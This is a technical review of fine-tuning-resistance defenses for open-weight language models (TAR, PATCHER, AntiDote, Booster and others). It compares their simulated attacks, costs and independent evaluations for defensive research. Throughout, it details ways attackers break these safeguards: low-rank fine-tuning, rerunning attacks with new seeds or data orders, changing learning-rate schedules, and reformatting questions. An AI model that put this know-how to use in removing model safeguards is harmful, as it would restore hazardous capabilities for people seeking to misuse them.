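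These objectives give the larger gradient to whichever side is losing. At d = 3, the patched model clearly prefers the harmful answer, and the gradient with respect to d has size 0.95 for the defender and 0.05 for the adversary. At d = −3, the sizes swap.

Simulating attacks with a hypernetwork saves resources because no attack needs dozens of consecutive training steps. The resources needed for each attack still grow with the size of the language model, although Sanyal and colleagues describe them as constant. The output parts of the hypernetwork have to grow with the layers they patch, and every update still runs the full language model forward and backward.

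AntiDote also presents its method as a way to avoid biased gradients, because the defender can differentiate through a hypernetwork but can't easily differentiate through fine-tuning. The gradient may be exact for the patch the hypernetwork generates, but nothing in the training makes that patch resemble the weights an attacker would reach by fine-tuning on harmful text, so the simulated attack can still be inaccurate. The patch can also change with the prompt, which gives the simulated adversary an advantage over a real attacker, who has to use one set of weights for every prompt. However, the simulated adversary is limited to low-rank changes, which makes it weaker in that respect.

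Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with 52 attacks. They report that it was up to 27.4% more robust than earlier defenses and reduced general ability by less than 0.5%. The attacks include jailbreak prompts and manipulation of activations as well as changes to the weights, so a good overall score is weaker evidence of resistance to fine-tuning than it would be if all 52 were fine-tuning attacks.

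### PATCHER

PATCHER keeps real fine-tuning in the inner loop and saves money by doing it rarely. The defender runs one long attack and stores its attack vector, δ. Adding δ to the current weights then gives an approximate attacked copy without another attack. The defense loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta)=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

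where L_safe is the ordinary next-token loss on refusals and α is now a mixing weight, set to 0.5. With the main settings, training goes as follows:

```
repeat 15 times:
    θ_att ← θ
    300 times:    update θ_att by one step on harmful answers
    δ ← θ_att − θ
    1,000 times:  θ ← θ − η ∇[ ½ L_safe(θ + δ) + ½ L_safe(θ) ]
```

Both loops use AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of four examples.

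The loss avoids two weaknesses of TAR's refusal training. It requires the attacked copy to give the refusal, not just prefer it to one harmful answer. It also trains refusals at the released weights, which TAR's tamper-resistance loss does not do. Raising α, which sets the balance between the two terms, improved resistance, but at α = 1 the released model sometimes wrote incoherent text. With α above 0.5, the loss on refusals was also lower with the attack vector added than without it, so the model had come to rely on a change that only an attacker would make.

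TAR treats the attack vector δ as a constant for one update, and PATCHER does so for a thousand. By the last update, θ + δ may be some distance from where a new attack on θ would end. The PATCHER paper offers two propositions to justify treating δ as a constant. Both concern the relative error of the defender's gradient, which is the length of its difference from the exact meta-gradient divided by the length of the exact meta-gradient.

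The proposition about attack length compares a simulated attack of T_train steps with a real attack of T_test steps. For a small learning rate η, the relative error is at most about

$$\eta\left[M_-\,T_{\text{test}}+M_+\,G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\right]$$

M₋ and M₊ limit how sharply the harmful loss and the refusal loss can curve. G limits how large the attacker's gradient can be relative to the defender's during the steps the simulation leaves out. The proof assumes that the simulated and real attacks both use plain gradient descent with the same data and learning rate, and that the real attack is at least as long.

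The guarantee on the gradient improves as the simulated attack gets closer in length to the real one, but the term in the bound from the first-order approximation, ηM₋T_test, stays the same however long the simulation is.

The researchers then varied the length of the simulated attack. The defense was weak at 50 steps, improved quickly up to 300, and improved more slowly after that. They see this as close to what the proposition predicts, but the numbers fit poorly. Their standard test attack lasts 2,000 steps, so going from 50 simulated steps to 300 reduces the difference in length between the two attacks from 1,950 steps to 1,700, or by 13%. Such a small change in one term of an upper bound can't account for such a large improvement. The bound also keeps falling after 300 steps, when the gains in the experiment slow down.

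The mix of examples in the test attack may be a simpler explanation for why much longer simulated attacks add little. Only 200 of the test attack's 1,000 examples are harmful, and the rest are school mathematics. In 2,000 steps with batches of four, the attacker trains on about 1,600 harmful examples, counting repeats. A simulated attack of 300 steps uses 1,200, all of them harmful. Measured in harmful examples, PATCHER's simulated attack is already three quarters as long as the real one. Comparing 300 steps with 2,000 therefore exaggerates how far the protection extends beyond the training.

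The proposition about reuse assumes that the simulated and real attacks have the same length T. After k updates with the same attack vector, the bound on the error grows by about

$$\eta^2 M_- M_+ T k$$

The reasoning is that k small updates don't move the weights far, and a small move changes the attack vector only slightly. These two small effects multiply, so η appears squared. But T and k are large, and with PATCHER's settings η²Tk is 0.00003, so the extra term reaches 1 when M₋ and M₊ are each about 180. Whether reuse is safe therefore depends on the model's curvature. The proof again covers plain gradient descent, while the experiments use AdamW.

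The table gives attack success, in percent, from an experiment that tested three reuse lengths on three sets of harmful requests. The last column gives the estimated total number of gradient calculations, assuming 15,000 defense updates in every case.

| Updates per attack vector | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | Gradient calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8 | 13.9 | 16.6 | 52,500 |
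| 500 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 39,000 |
| 1,000 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 | 34,500 |

Attack success changes little between 200 and 500 updates, but rises by 6 to 8 points at 1,000. The main experiments use 1,000, but on these figures 500 looks like the better choice because it takes only about 13% more compute.

### How well PATCHER works

The main tests use Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers taught the base version to follow general instructions and then applied each defense. The table shows attack success in percent after full-parameter fine-tuning, first for ordinary safety training and then for PATCHER.

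| Attacker's harmful data | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0 → 18.2 | 38.8 → 18.1 | 58.6 → 26.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 → 37.1 | 29.8 → 18.8 | 66.6 → 47.8 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 → 71.4 | 25.2 → 15.7 | 71.1 → 57.3 |

PATCHER defended best against fine-tuning on BeaverTails, which its simulated attacks also used. When the attacker fine-tuned on Toxic-DPO instead, the model still gave harmful answers to most AdvBench and HEx-PHI requests.

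Low-rank attacks at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ broke PATCHER more than 60% of the time. Against these attacks, PATCHER had only a small lead over ordinary safety training, 6.5 points at rank 32 and 10.6 at rank 128.

The choice of judge raises a bigger doubt about the headline result. The main tests used Qwen3-Max, a large language model, to judge which replies were harmful. Attacks with BeaverTails data succeeded 51.1% of the time against ordinary safety training and 20.9% against PATCHER, averaged over the three sets of requests. When the researchers repeated the evaluation with four other language models as judges, the rates were 13.5% to 21.6% for ordinary safety training and 10.2% to 16.9% for PATCHER. Attacks still succeeded less often against PATCHER with every judge, but the difference was 3 to 6 percentage points instead of 30.

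A student also labeled 650 replies by hand and agreed with 74% to 81% of Qwen3-Max's harmful verdicts, depending on the set of requests. This is only partly reassuring. Qwen3-Max had marked 21% of those replies as harmful, about the same as its rate for PATCHER and far below its rate for ordinary safety training, so the sample probably contained few replies from the model with ordinary safety training, whose replies the judges disagree about most. PATCHER very likely helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

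### Time and memory in the same test

The researchers also measured the cost of each defense on the 1.5-billion-weight model. The seconds per update follow from the other columns.

| Method | Updates to the released weights | Hours | Memory | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 15,000 | 1.00 | 35.0 GB | 0.24 |
| Booster | 15,000 | 3.32 | 54.3 GB | 0.80 |
| TAR | 250 | 2.50 | 70.6 GB | 36 |
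| PATCHER | 15,000 | 2.25 | 44.1 GB | 0.54 |

PATCHER takes about as long as its number of gradient calculations would predict. Its 15 attacks take 4,500 calculations and its 15,000 defense updates take two each, for a total of 34,500, which is 2.3 times as many as ordinary safety training takes. Most of the extra time therefore goes into the second loss in each defense update, not the attacks. The extra memory mainly holds the attack vector.

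TAR and PATCHER took a similar number of hours only because the researchers gave TAR so few updates. Each TAR update took 67 times as long as a PATCHER update. At that speed, the 750 updates of a hazardous-knowledge run would take 7.5 hours on this small model, even with batches of four examples instead of 64.

A parallel version of PATCHER runs the attacks on separate GPUs while the defense continues. It finished in 1.55 hours but needed 91.0 GB of memory in total. The defender uses an attack on an older version of the model and computes δ by subtracting the current weights from the weights of that attacked copy. Adding δ to the current weights restores the old attacked copy, which cancels the defense updates made in the meantime. This raised attack success only slightly on AdvBench, from 18.2% to 19.0%, but on BeaverTails it rose from 18.1% to 26.1%.

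### Why TAR did so badly

In the same comparison, attacks on the TAR model succeeded 91.2% of the time on AdvBench, compared with 56.0% for ordinary safety training. However, the TAR configuration, given in an appendix, differs greatly from the refusal run of Tamirisa and colleagues, so the result may not show that TAR is worse than no special defense.

| Setting | Original refusal run | PATCHER comparison |
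|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with Meta's refusal training | Base model with general instruction training only |
| Outer steps | 100 | 250 |
| Weight on tamper resistance, relative to the retain loss | 0.1 | 4 |
| Batch size in simulated attacks | 64 | 4 |
| Examples per simulated attack | 4,096 | 256 |

The starting model is probably the most important difference. TAR is meant to strengthen an existing safeguard, but the appendix doesn't mention any refusal training before TAR. TAR's own loss also gave the model little to learn from, since it used only 1,000 answer pairs (250 batches of four), while ordinary safety training used 60,000 refusal examples, counting repeats.

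Other results from the comparison suggest that the TAR model never refused reliably. A jailbreak that puts sample harmful answers in the prompt, without any fine-tuning, succeeded 40.5% of the time against TAR and 12.0% of the time against ordinary safety training. The researchers searched for good settings for Booster but describe no such search for TAR, whose tamper-resistance weight was 40 times as high as in the original refusal run.

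The comparison on the larger model, Llama3-8B, is fairer. TAR training ran out of memory on this model, so the researchers tested the checkpoint released by TAR's developers. The table gives attack success in percent after full-parameter fine-tuning.

| Llama3-8B model | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 90.7 | 48.3 | 91.3 |
| TAR, released checkpoint | 80.8 | 64.8 | 76.2 |
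| PATCHER | 56.4 | 26.0 | 55.5 |

Here TAR beat ordinary safety training on two of the three sets of requests, which is closer to the modest benefit that Tamirisa and colleagues found for refusal. PATCHER did better than TAR on all three but, unlike TAR, had trained on the attacker's kind of data. The released checkpoint had the advantage of Meta's refusal training, so the comparison is confounded in both directions. The results are reasonable evidence that PATCHER protects refusals better than TAR, but they don't cover hazardous knowledge, for which TAR used a different loss and worked much better than it did for refusals.

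### The largest models tried

None of these methods has a published test on a very large model.

| Method | Simulated attack | Weights the defender trains | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 64 steps, repeated for every update | All | 8 billion (Llama-3-8B) |
| Booster | One step of fixed length | Low-rank addition | 9 billion (Gemma2-9B) |
| AntiDote | Generated low-rank patch | Low-rank addition | 27 billion |
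| PATCHER | 300 steps, reused for 1,000 updates | All | 8 billion (Llama3-8B) |

AntiDote has been used on larger models than the other methods, largely because its defense is low-rank. At two bytes per weight, a frozen model with 27 billion weights takes 54 GB, and the defender needs gradients and optimizer state only for the hypernetwork and the small low-rank addition. Training every weight of the same model with TAR would take about 430 GB for the arrays alone.

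## How long the protection lasts when the attacker keeps training

TAR's simulated attacks last 64 steps, but its developers tested it against attacks of 500 steps. The training objective doesn't cover steps 65 to 500, so any protection there is a side effect of training on the first 64.

There is some reason to expect the protection to last beyond the 64 simulated steps. A fine-tuning step depends only on the current weights, the optimizer's state and the next batch. If the copy still learns the harmful text as poorly after 64 steps as it did at the start, the 65th step will probably achieve little too. But at the same learning rate, AdamW can move the weights almost eight times as far in 500 steps as in 64, to values at which the defender never measured the loss.

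### Longer simulations give longer plateaus

Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with K set to 8, 16, 32 and 64, then attacked each one for 1,000 steps on held-out biosecurity text. In every case the attacker's loss plateaued and then fell. With a larger K, the plateau was higher and ended later. They conclude that a defender can use more compute to gain robustness by making K, the length of the inner loop, as large as possible. The trend agrees with what Henderson and colleagues found for MLAC and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* found for PATCHER.

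The TAR experiment leaves some doubt about whether a larger K itself caused the longer plateau. It measured the attacker's loss, not accuracy on hazardous questions, and did not compare the general ability of the four models. A larger K may have damaged the model more, which could explain some of the longer plateau. If all four versions had the same number of outer steps, the K = 64 version also went through eight times as much simulated fine-tuning as the K = 8 version. The largest K tested was 64, so the trend is weak evidence about the effect of 1,000 simulated steps.

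### Where the plateau ends

In the first release of TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. For the corrected version, they repeated one 1,000-step attack on the biosecurity model five times, changing only the order of the data. The loss plateaued for about 500 steps in all five runs, then varied widely between them.

That variation favors the attacker, who can try several orders and keep the best result. If one order in five broke the safeguard within 1,000 steps, an attacker who tried ten would succeed about 89% of the time. One in five is only an illustration, since five runs are too few to estimate the real rate. Ten attempts would take a little over two hours on the eight GPUs assumed earlier.

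The plateau also lasted about as long as the attacks the developers normally used for testing. This may be a coincidence, but they revised TAR when attacks broke it, and a method developed that way may become fitted to the length of its tests.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured much shorter delays when they fine-tuned protected models on hazardous biology. The runs seem to have ended once WMDP accuracy passed about 60%, or after 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps for TAR and for RMU, which does not simulate attacks, with the final accuracy in brackets.

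| Learning rate | TAR | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 510 (30.7%) | 510 (55.8%) |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 126 (60.9%) | 40 (62.5%) |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 76 (62.0%) | 33 (62.6%) |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66 (63.8%) | 30 (63.4%) |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 66 (61.8%) | 23 (65.1%) |

At the four higher learning rates, TAR took two to three times as many steps to break as RMU. At the lowest rate, 10⁻⁶, TAR was almost unaffected, probably because the attack stopped too soon. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives a rough measure of how far the weights could have moved. At the next three rates, TAR broke when this product reached 0.0006 to 0.0007. The attack at 10⁻⁶ ended at 0.0005, so another 100 or 200 steps might have broken TAR there too. A claim that a model resists 500 steps therefore means little without the learning rate.

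The length of TAR's simulated attacks does not explain these failures, because they reach a product of up to 0.0026, well beyond the point where the model broke here. The attacks that broke the model must have differed from the simulated ones in some other way, such as their data. The paper also gives the base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the original TAR models used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the two groups may have tested different models.

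### Short-horizon bias

Researchers who train through an inner loop have seen a related problem before. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied programs that tune a learning rate by training briefly and measuring the loss at the end. They found that settings chosen this way can be very poor for long training runs, and called this effect short-horizon bias.

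The explanation uses a loss shaped like a long, narrow valley, with noisy gradients. A high learning rate makes the weights bounce between the steep walls, which keeps the loss up, but it also carries them along the flat floor toward the minimum. Cutting the rate stops the bouncing and lowers the loss at once, but progress along the floor then nearly stops. If the program evaluates only the next few steps, it measures the immediate drop in loss but not the effect of the slower progress afterward.

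Wu and colleagues tested training schedules on a simulated valley-shaped loss with 1,000 dimensions. After 250 steps, the loss was 63.9 with a schedule that minimized it one step ahead, compared with 4.25 with a schedule optimized for step 250. They then tuned schedules for a small network that reads handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps of training, the loss was more than a thousand times as high with the schedule tuned over 100 steps as with the one tuned over all 20,000.

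A version of the earlier quadratic example shows how a defender could make the same mistake. Suppose the attacker uses plain gradient descent with learning rate α. The defender can place the weights a fixed distance d from the attacker's optimum, in a direction of any curvature h. After K steps of the attack, the harmful loss is

$$\tfrac12\,h\,d^2\,(1-\alpha h)^{2K}$$

A steep direction gives a high loss at first, but the attack soon removes it. The loss after K steps is highest when αh = 1/(2K + 1), so a defender who plans for 64 steps chooses a direction almost eight times as steep as one who plans for 500. The table gives the harmful loss for each plan, scaled so that the 500-step plan starts at 1.

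| Defender plans for | Loss at release | After 64 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 steps | 7.76 | 2.87 | 0.003 |
| 500 steps | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The first plan is three times as good at step 64 but more than a hundred times worse at step 500, so testing only at step 64 would lead to choosing the wrong defense.

### How far the comparison holds

Wu and colleagues tuned learning rates, whereas a defender tunes starting weights. *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (2021) cautions that researchers have mainly seen short-horizon bias in optimizer settings such as the learning rate, which affect how fast training approaches a solution but do not directly change the solution. The original effect also required both noise and curvature that differed by direction. When either was missing, looking one step ahead gave the best schedule.

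But the bias does occur with starting weights. In *Large-Scale Meta-Learning with Continual Trajectory Shifting*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2021) looked for good starting points on a set of artificial two-dimensional tasks. Starting points optimized for 25 steps of training did poorly after 100. With image classifiers, results on new datasets kept improving as they lengthened the inner loop to 1,000 steps. The bias also appears without noise in the quadratic example, because the defender there chooses a direction instead of a learning rate.

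Wu and colleagues say the bias does not apply to few-shot learning, because the real training there also lasts only a few steps. A defender cannot assume that an attacker's training will be that short, because the attacker chooses the number of steps.

The comparison gives a good reason to expect protection to fade, but it doesn't show when. TAR's plateau lasted about eight times as long as its simulated attacks, much longer than the quadratic example suggests. That example has no counterpart to TAR's entropy loss, which rewards the defender for keeping the attack from making any progress.

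Shin and colleagues also found that long inner loops create many poor local minima for the outer loop. They avoided these by starting with one inner step and gradually adding more. TAR uses 64 steps from the beginning, so a defender who wants much longer simulations might do better to increase the number of steps gradually.

### Fifteen defenses and four kinds of objective

Zloczower and colleagues argue that the problem extends well beyond simulated attacks. They reviewed fifteen defenses against harmful fine-tuning and sorted them by aim. Anchoring defenses are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behavior, while self-destruction defenses allow the learning but are meant to make it ruin the model's general ability. They also sorted the defenses by training objective and found four templates, each of which adds something to an ordinary loss for safety and usefulness.

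| Template | What the defender trains for | Defenses | Where protection can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Safe behavior under any small change to weights or activations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | Fine-tuning moves the model further than the small changes |
| Information removal | Activations on harmful text that carry little usable information | RepNoise, KT-IPA | Fine-tuning builds new activations |
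| Look-ahead | A chosen result after a simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA | The real attack outlasts the simulated one |
| Coupling | A link between learning harm and losing ability | SEAM, SDD | Fine-tuning breaks the link |

KT-IPA combines two templates. AntiDote could also go under look-ahead, since its hypernetwork produces a simulated attack, and the paper's text discusses it there.

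The researchers point out that all four defenses prepare for a limited attacker and that nothing enforces the protection after release. The defenses therefore come with no guarantee, but they could still work, since machine learning always trains on a limited set of cases and often works beyond them. The argument is also weaker for information removal. If a defense really erased hazardous knowledge, the protection wouldn't need to be enforced after release, and the attacker would have to supply the knowledge again.

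### Six defenses under a longer attack

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defenses on four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. Three of the defenses, Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning, came from the robust-basin group. Vaccine trains refusals while disturbing the model's activations, and VAA disturbs the weights and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst. SDD, from the coupling group, trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text. The other two defenses were Booster and CTRAP.

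Of the six methods tested, only Booster and CTRAP simulate an attack, and each simulates a single step. The test did not include TAR or MLAC.

The attacker used low-rank fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps, at peak learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The researchers tested six defenses on four models at all three rates, for a total of 72 defended runs, and attacked each undefended model in the same way. They saved 21 checkpoints from every run. At each checkpoint, an automatic judge rated the model's replies to 1,000 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 to 1 for how useful they would be to someone with harmful aims. The researchers measured capability as the average accuracy on four general tests with a total of 600 questions.

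All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of the attacker's training than at release, by 0.372 on average (range 0.022 to 0.520). In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch and took about as much training to rise as it did in the undefended model, so many of the defenses barely delayed the attack.

A defense has not necessarily failed if the model becomes more harmful after release, because the model may still be much less harmful than an undefended one. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, however, the protection was almost gone. The six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

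Elsewhere the results were more mixed. These four cases also used the highest learning rate.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | Capability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | Peak of 0.363, then 0.241 at the end | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine produced a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the released one. With VAA, the attack on Qwen3 left the model doing no better than guessing on the general tests, so an attacker would have little use for it.

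VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the pattern, since harmfulness stayed low at all three learning rates. But the defended model started with a capability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr. It may have resisted harmful training partly because the defense had already damaged it, and few developers would release a model that had lost so much capability. The researchers also note that an even longer attack might overcome the defense.

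Each combination ran with only one random seed, so small differences between defenses could be chance, although chance is very unlikely to explain 72 rises out of 72. The attacks also repeated the same 9,000 examples from a single dataset, so an attacker with more varied data might do better. None of the six defenses came from the information-removal group, where the argument from the templates is weakest.

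The result is a warning about TAR, but it may not carry over, because TAR's simulated attacks are 64 times as long as Booster's or CTRAP's and TAR tries to block the attack at many points along the way. Hossain and colleagues provide some evidence on a variant of TAR, which they tuned, along with Booster, against a weak low-rank attack of at most 64 steps with only 2% harmful data. After that attack, the tuned TAR variant lowered harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22, and tuned Booster lowered it on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under their full-strength attack, every version of both defenses scored at least 0.82 for harmfulness. That attack used both more steps and a higher share of harmful data, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

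### Drawing and reading the curve

A single score after 500 steps can't distinguish a defense that holds from one that is about to fail. Zloczower and colleagues instead plot harmfulness and capability throughout the attack. A developer can make the same plot as follows:

```
choose the data, data order, learning rate and schedule of one attack
for the undefended model and the defended model:
    run the attack, saving checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 22, …
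    at each checkpoint, measure
        harmfulness on the same held-out harmful prompts
        capability on the same general questions
plot harmfulness and capability against steps, on a logarithmic axis
repeat with other learning rates and random seeds
```

Capability at step 0 is best read first, since a defended model that starts far below the undefended one has already lost usefulness. The horizontal gap between the two harmfulness curves shows the delay. If the undefended model reaches a harmfulness of 0.4 after 50 steps and the defended one after 400, the defense has multiplied the required steps by eight. On a logarithmic step axis, the same multiple always has the same width. The vertical gap at the end shows how much protection remains.

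The attacker can use any checkpoint saved during training. On Qwen3 with VAA, an earlier checkpoint was more harmful than the final one and may also have been more capable. A fair summary of the protection is therefore the highest harmfulness at any checkpoint where the model is still useful. One way to define useful is Hossain and colleagues' limit of a 10% relative drop in capability.

The left side of the plot may understate what a short attack can do. Zloczower and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 337 steps, so at step 33 it was only about a tenth of its peak. An attacker who planned a short run would raise it sooner. To find out what 100 steps can do, a developer should run a separate attack with a learning-rate schedule made for 100 steps.

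The test should continue until more training stops helping the attacker. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule from research on adversarial examples, which is to check that doubling the number of attack steps does not make the attack more successful. If a defended model never reaches the chosen level of harm, the accurate result is a lower bound, such as "more than 3,375 steps" for a test that ended at step 3,375.

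### What a delay is worth

Even a twofold or threefold delay can stop people who follow a standard recipe and give up when it fails, and it makes an honest user less likely to remove a safeguard by accident. It also multiplies the training time spent on each failed attempt while an attacker searches for settings that work. Rosati and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction, treating slower training as useful against accidents but separate from security against motivated attackers, whose skill and budgets vary.

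The delays measured so far are very small for a determined attacker. By the earlier estimates, 500 steps of full-parameter fine-tuning on an eight-billion-weight model take less than seven minutes on eight GPUs, so a tenfold delay adds about an hour. With 1% of the compute used to pretrain Llama 3 8B, an attacker could run about nine million such steps. TAR's threat model excludes attackers who use a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, but TAR's plateau ends after thousands of times less compute than that.

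An informed attacker may also be able to remove the delay instead of training for longer. Rosati and colleagues proved that for a broad class of defenses that slow training, an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore the original speed by making the model larger, with the required computation growing only linearly with the model's size. The proof doesn't establish that this would work on TAR.

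As Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge, tamper resistance makes an attack harder at first but attackers can eventually get around it, and a developer can't recall released weights. Once one person has trained past the plateau and posted the resulting model, everyone else can download it without doing any training themselves.

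## Which attacks defended models withstand in testing

A real attack can differ from the simulated ones in its data, the random order of its examples, its learning rate, optimizer or batch size, and which weights it changes. TAR's developers tested many of these differences. Their corrected biosecurity model withstood most of the attacks, including those that used unfamiliar hazardous text. But an earlier version failed to withstand some of the developers' own attacks when other researchers ran them several times.

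### What TAR's 26 tests varied

All 26 tests of the corrected biosecurity model last 500 steps, compared with 64 for the simulated attacks. The table groups the tests by their other differences from those attacks.

| Difference from the simulated attacks | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| None, apart from length | 2 |
| Hazardous text that the defender had not used | 2 |
| Harmless text only | 2 |
| Harmless and hazardous text in sequence | 2 |
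| Optimizer | 6 |
| Learning rate (one test also changes the schedule) | 2 |
| Learning-rate schedule | 4 |
| Batch size | 4 |
| Low-rank updates | 2 |

The model still scored at chance after both attacks with unfamiliar hazardous text, which is encouraging because a defender can't know what data an attacker will have. However, Tamirisa and colleagues could test this only for biosecurity, since they had no equally good unused dataset for the other two subjects. The model withstood the two sequence attacks only after the developers added a similar attack to its training.

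TAR's results were uneven against low-rank updates and some learning rates, and its protection against ordinary full-parameter fine-tuning also has gaps. Eight of the 26 attacks raised accuracy to between roughly 43% and 68%. The table's rows for low-rank updates and those learning rates contain only four tests, so at least four of the successful attacks must belong to other rows.

Each score is an average of three runs with different random seeds, so one run may have succeeded even when the average is low. A score of 43% could mean that one run restored accuracy to about 70% and the other two left it at about 30%, in which case an attacker would use the model from the first run.

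Most of the attacks were strong enough to make the tests informative. The same 26 attacks raised the RMU model's average accuracy from 31.2% to 64.9%. If no attack can push accuracy above the original Llama's 70.5%, at most three of the 26 can have left RMU's accuracy unchanged.

The tests provide less evidence about attackers who change several things at once. For example, no test combines low-rank updates with unfamiliar text, although people who fine-tune open models often use low-rank updates on their own data.

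### Repeating the developers' own attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) tested an earlier TAR biosecurity model and a RepNoise model, using the weights released by the developers. Their attacks used only fine-tuning, which both defenses' threat models cover. They ran six attacks on the TAR model, four from its developers and two of their own, each for 1,000 steps, the usual length in the original TAR tests.

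TAR's developers reported that two of their full-parameter attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with TAR's own code, changing the random seed. The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, but the best run of every attack reached more than 60%. An attacker could therefore get past the defense by rerunning an attack with different seeds.

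RepNoise had the same weakness. Its developers had not shuffled the attack data, so every repeat of a test gave the same result. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful of five runs with shuffled data made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

The attacks on TAR generally became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a standard program from Hugging Face. The way an attack is programmed can therefore make a defense look stronger than it is.

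**Learning-rate schedule.** One attack in the developers' tests gave very different results from run to run and sometimes failed. It succeeded consistently after Qi and colleagues changed only its learning-rate schedule. The developers had tested several schedules, but not this one.

Low-rank fine-tuning largely removed the safeguard, as the developers had already reported. Qi and colleagues objected that this result counted too little in the headline average. Of the original 28 attacks, 20 fine-tuned the model on the same biology collection, and only two used low-rank updates.

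Fine-tuning on TAR's retain set alone, which was meant to be harmless, also restored much of the model's accuracy on hazardous questions. The retain set turned out to contain some hazardous material, which undermines Qi and colleagues' argument that the knowledge must have survived in the weights because harmless data couldn't have taught it.

The first TAR model that the developers released seemed to have lost its hazardous knowledge when tested one way but not another. It scored at chance on the standard WMDP test, which compares the probabilities that a model gives to the four answer letters. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and had either GPT-4o or a person read the full replies, the model got more than 45% right without any fine-tuning.

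The developers' second model, which Qi and colleagues used for their fine-tuning tests, did not improve when they changed the format. But it had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. It also did noticeably worse on ordinary tasks when tested on a wider range of them than the TAR paper had covered, and it answered some harmful requests that the original Llama would have refused.

### How TAR's developers corrected their claim

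Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problems to two faults. The first was hazardous text in the retain set, which meant that TAR trained the model to preserve some of the knowledge it was supposed to block. The contamination also weakens the evidence from the harmless-data attack, because fine-tuning on that retain set could have taught the model hazardous material directly.

The second fault was the data-loading bug that made test attacks use examples in the same order as simulated attacks. If a test attack also had the same data and settings as a simulated one, it began by repeating an attack the model had trained against. The model could then do well by resisting only that particular sequence of examples.

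The developers cleaned the retain set, fixed the data order, trained new models and tested them again. The table compares the biosecurity results in the two versions of the paper, given as average WMDP accuracy after the attacks.

| | Earlier version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed resistance | Up to 5,000 steps | Hundreds of steps |
| Number of attacks | 28 | 26 |
| Length of the attacks | Usually 1,000 steps, sometimes 5,000 | 500 steps |
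| Accuracy with TAR | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| Accuracy with the next-best defense | 57.2% | 61.3% |
| Accuracy with TAR but no Random Mapping | 46.9% | 35.5% |

TAR's lead over the next-best defense is about 26 points in both versions, but the correction reduced the longest attack TAR is reported to resist by a factor of ten.

In the earlier tests, starting TAR with Random Mapping seemed to lower accuracy after the attacks by 15.6 points, and the developers called this first phase important for strong resistance. The last row of the table shows that this benefit almost vanished in the corrected tests. Developers who rely on faulty tests may therefore keep parts of a defense that contribute almost nothing.

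Other defenses also perform worse in independent tests than their developers claim. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attack the models, even the best defenses last only several hundred steps.

### Two benchmarks with different tests

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench partly because researchers had been testing each defense differently. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) introduced another benchmark for the same reason. Both benchmarks include a TAR model but measure different things.

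| | TamperBench | TamperTest |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 21 | 11 |
| TAR model | Weights released by TAR's developers | Second biosecurity model, also tested by Qi and colleagues |
| Main measure | Harmfulness of replies to harmful requests | WMDP biology errors combined with general accuracy |
| Attacks | Eight kinds of fine-tuning and one attack on internal activations | Four full-parameter attacks of 500 steps |
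| Attacker's tuning | 40 trials for each model and attack | Same settings for every model |
| Score reported | Most harmful trial that largely preserved general ability | Average over the whole attack |

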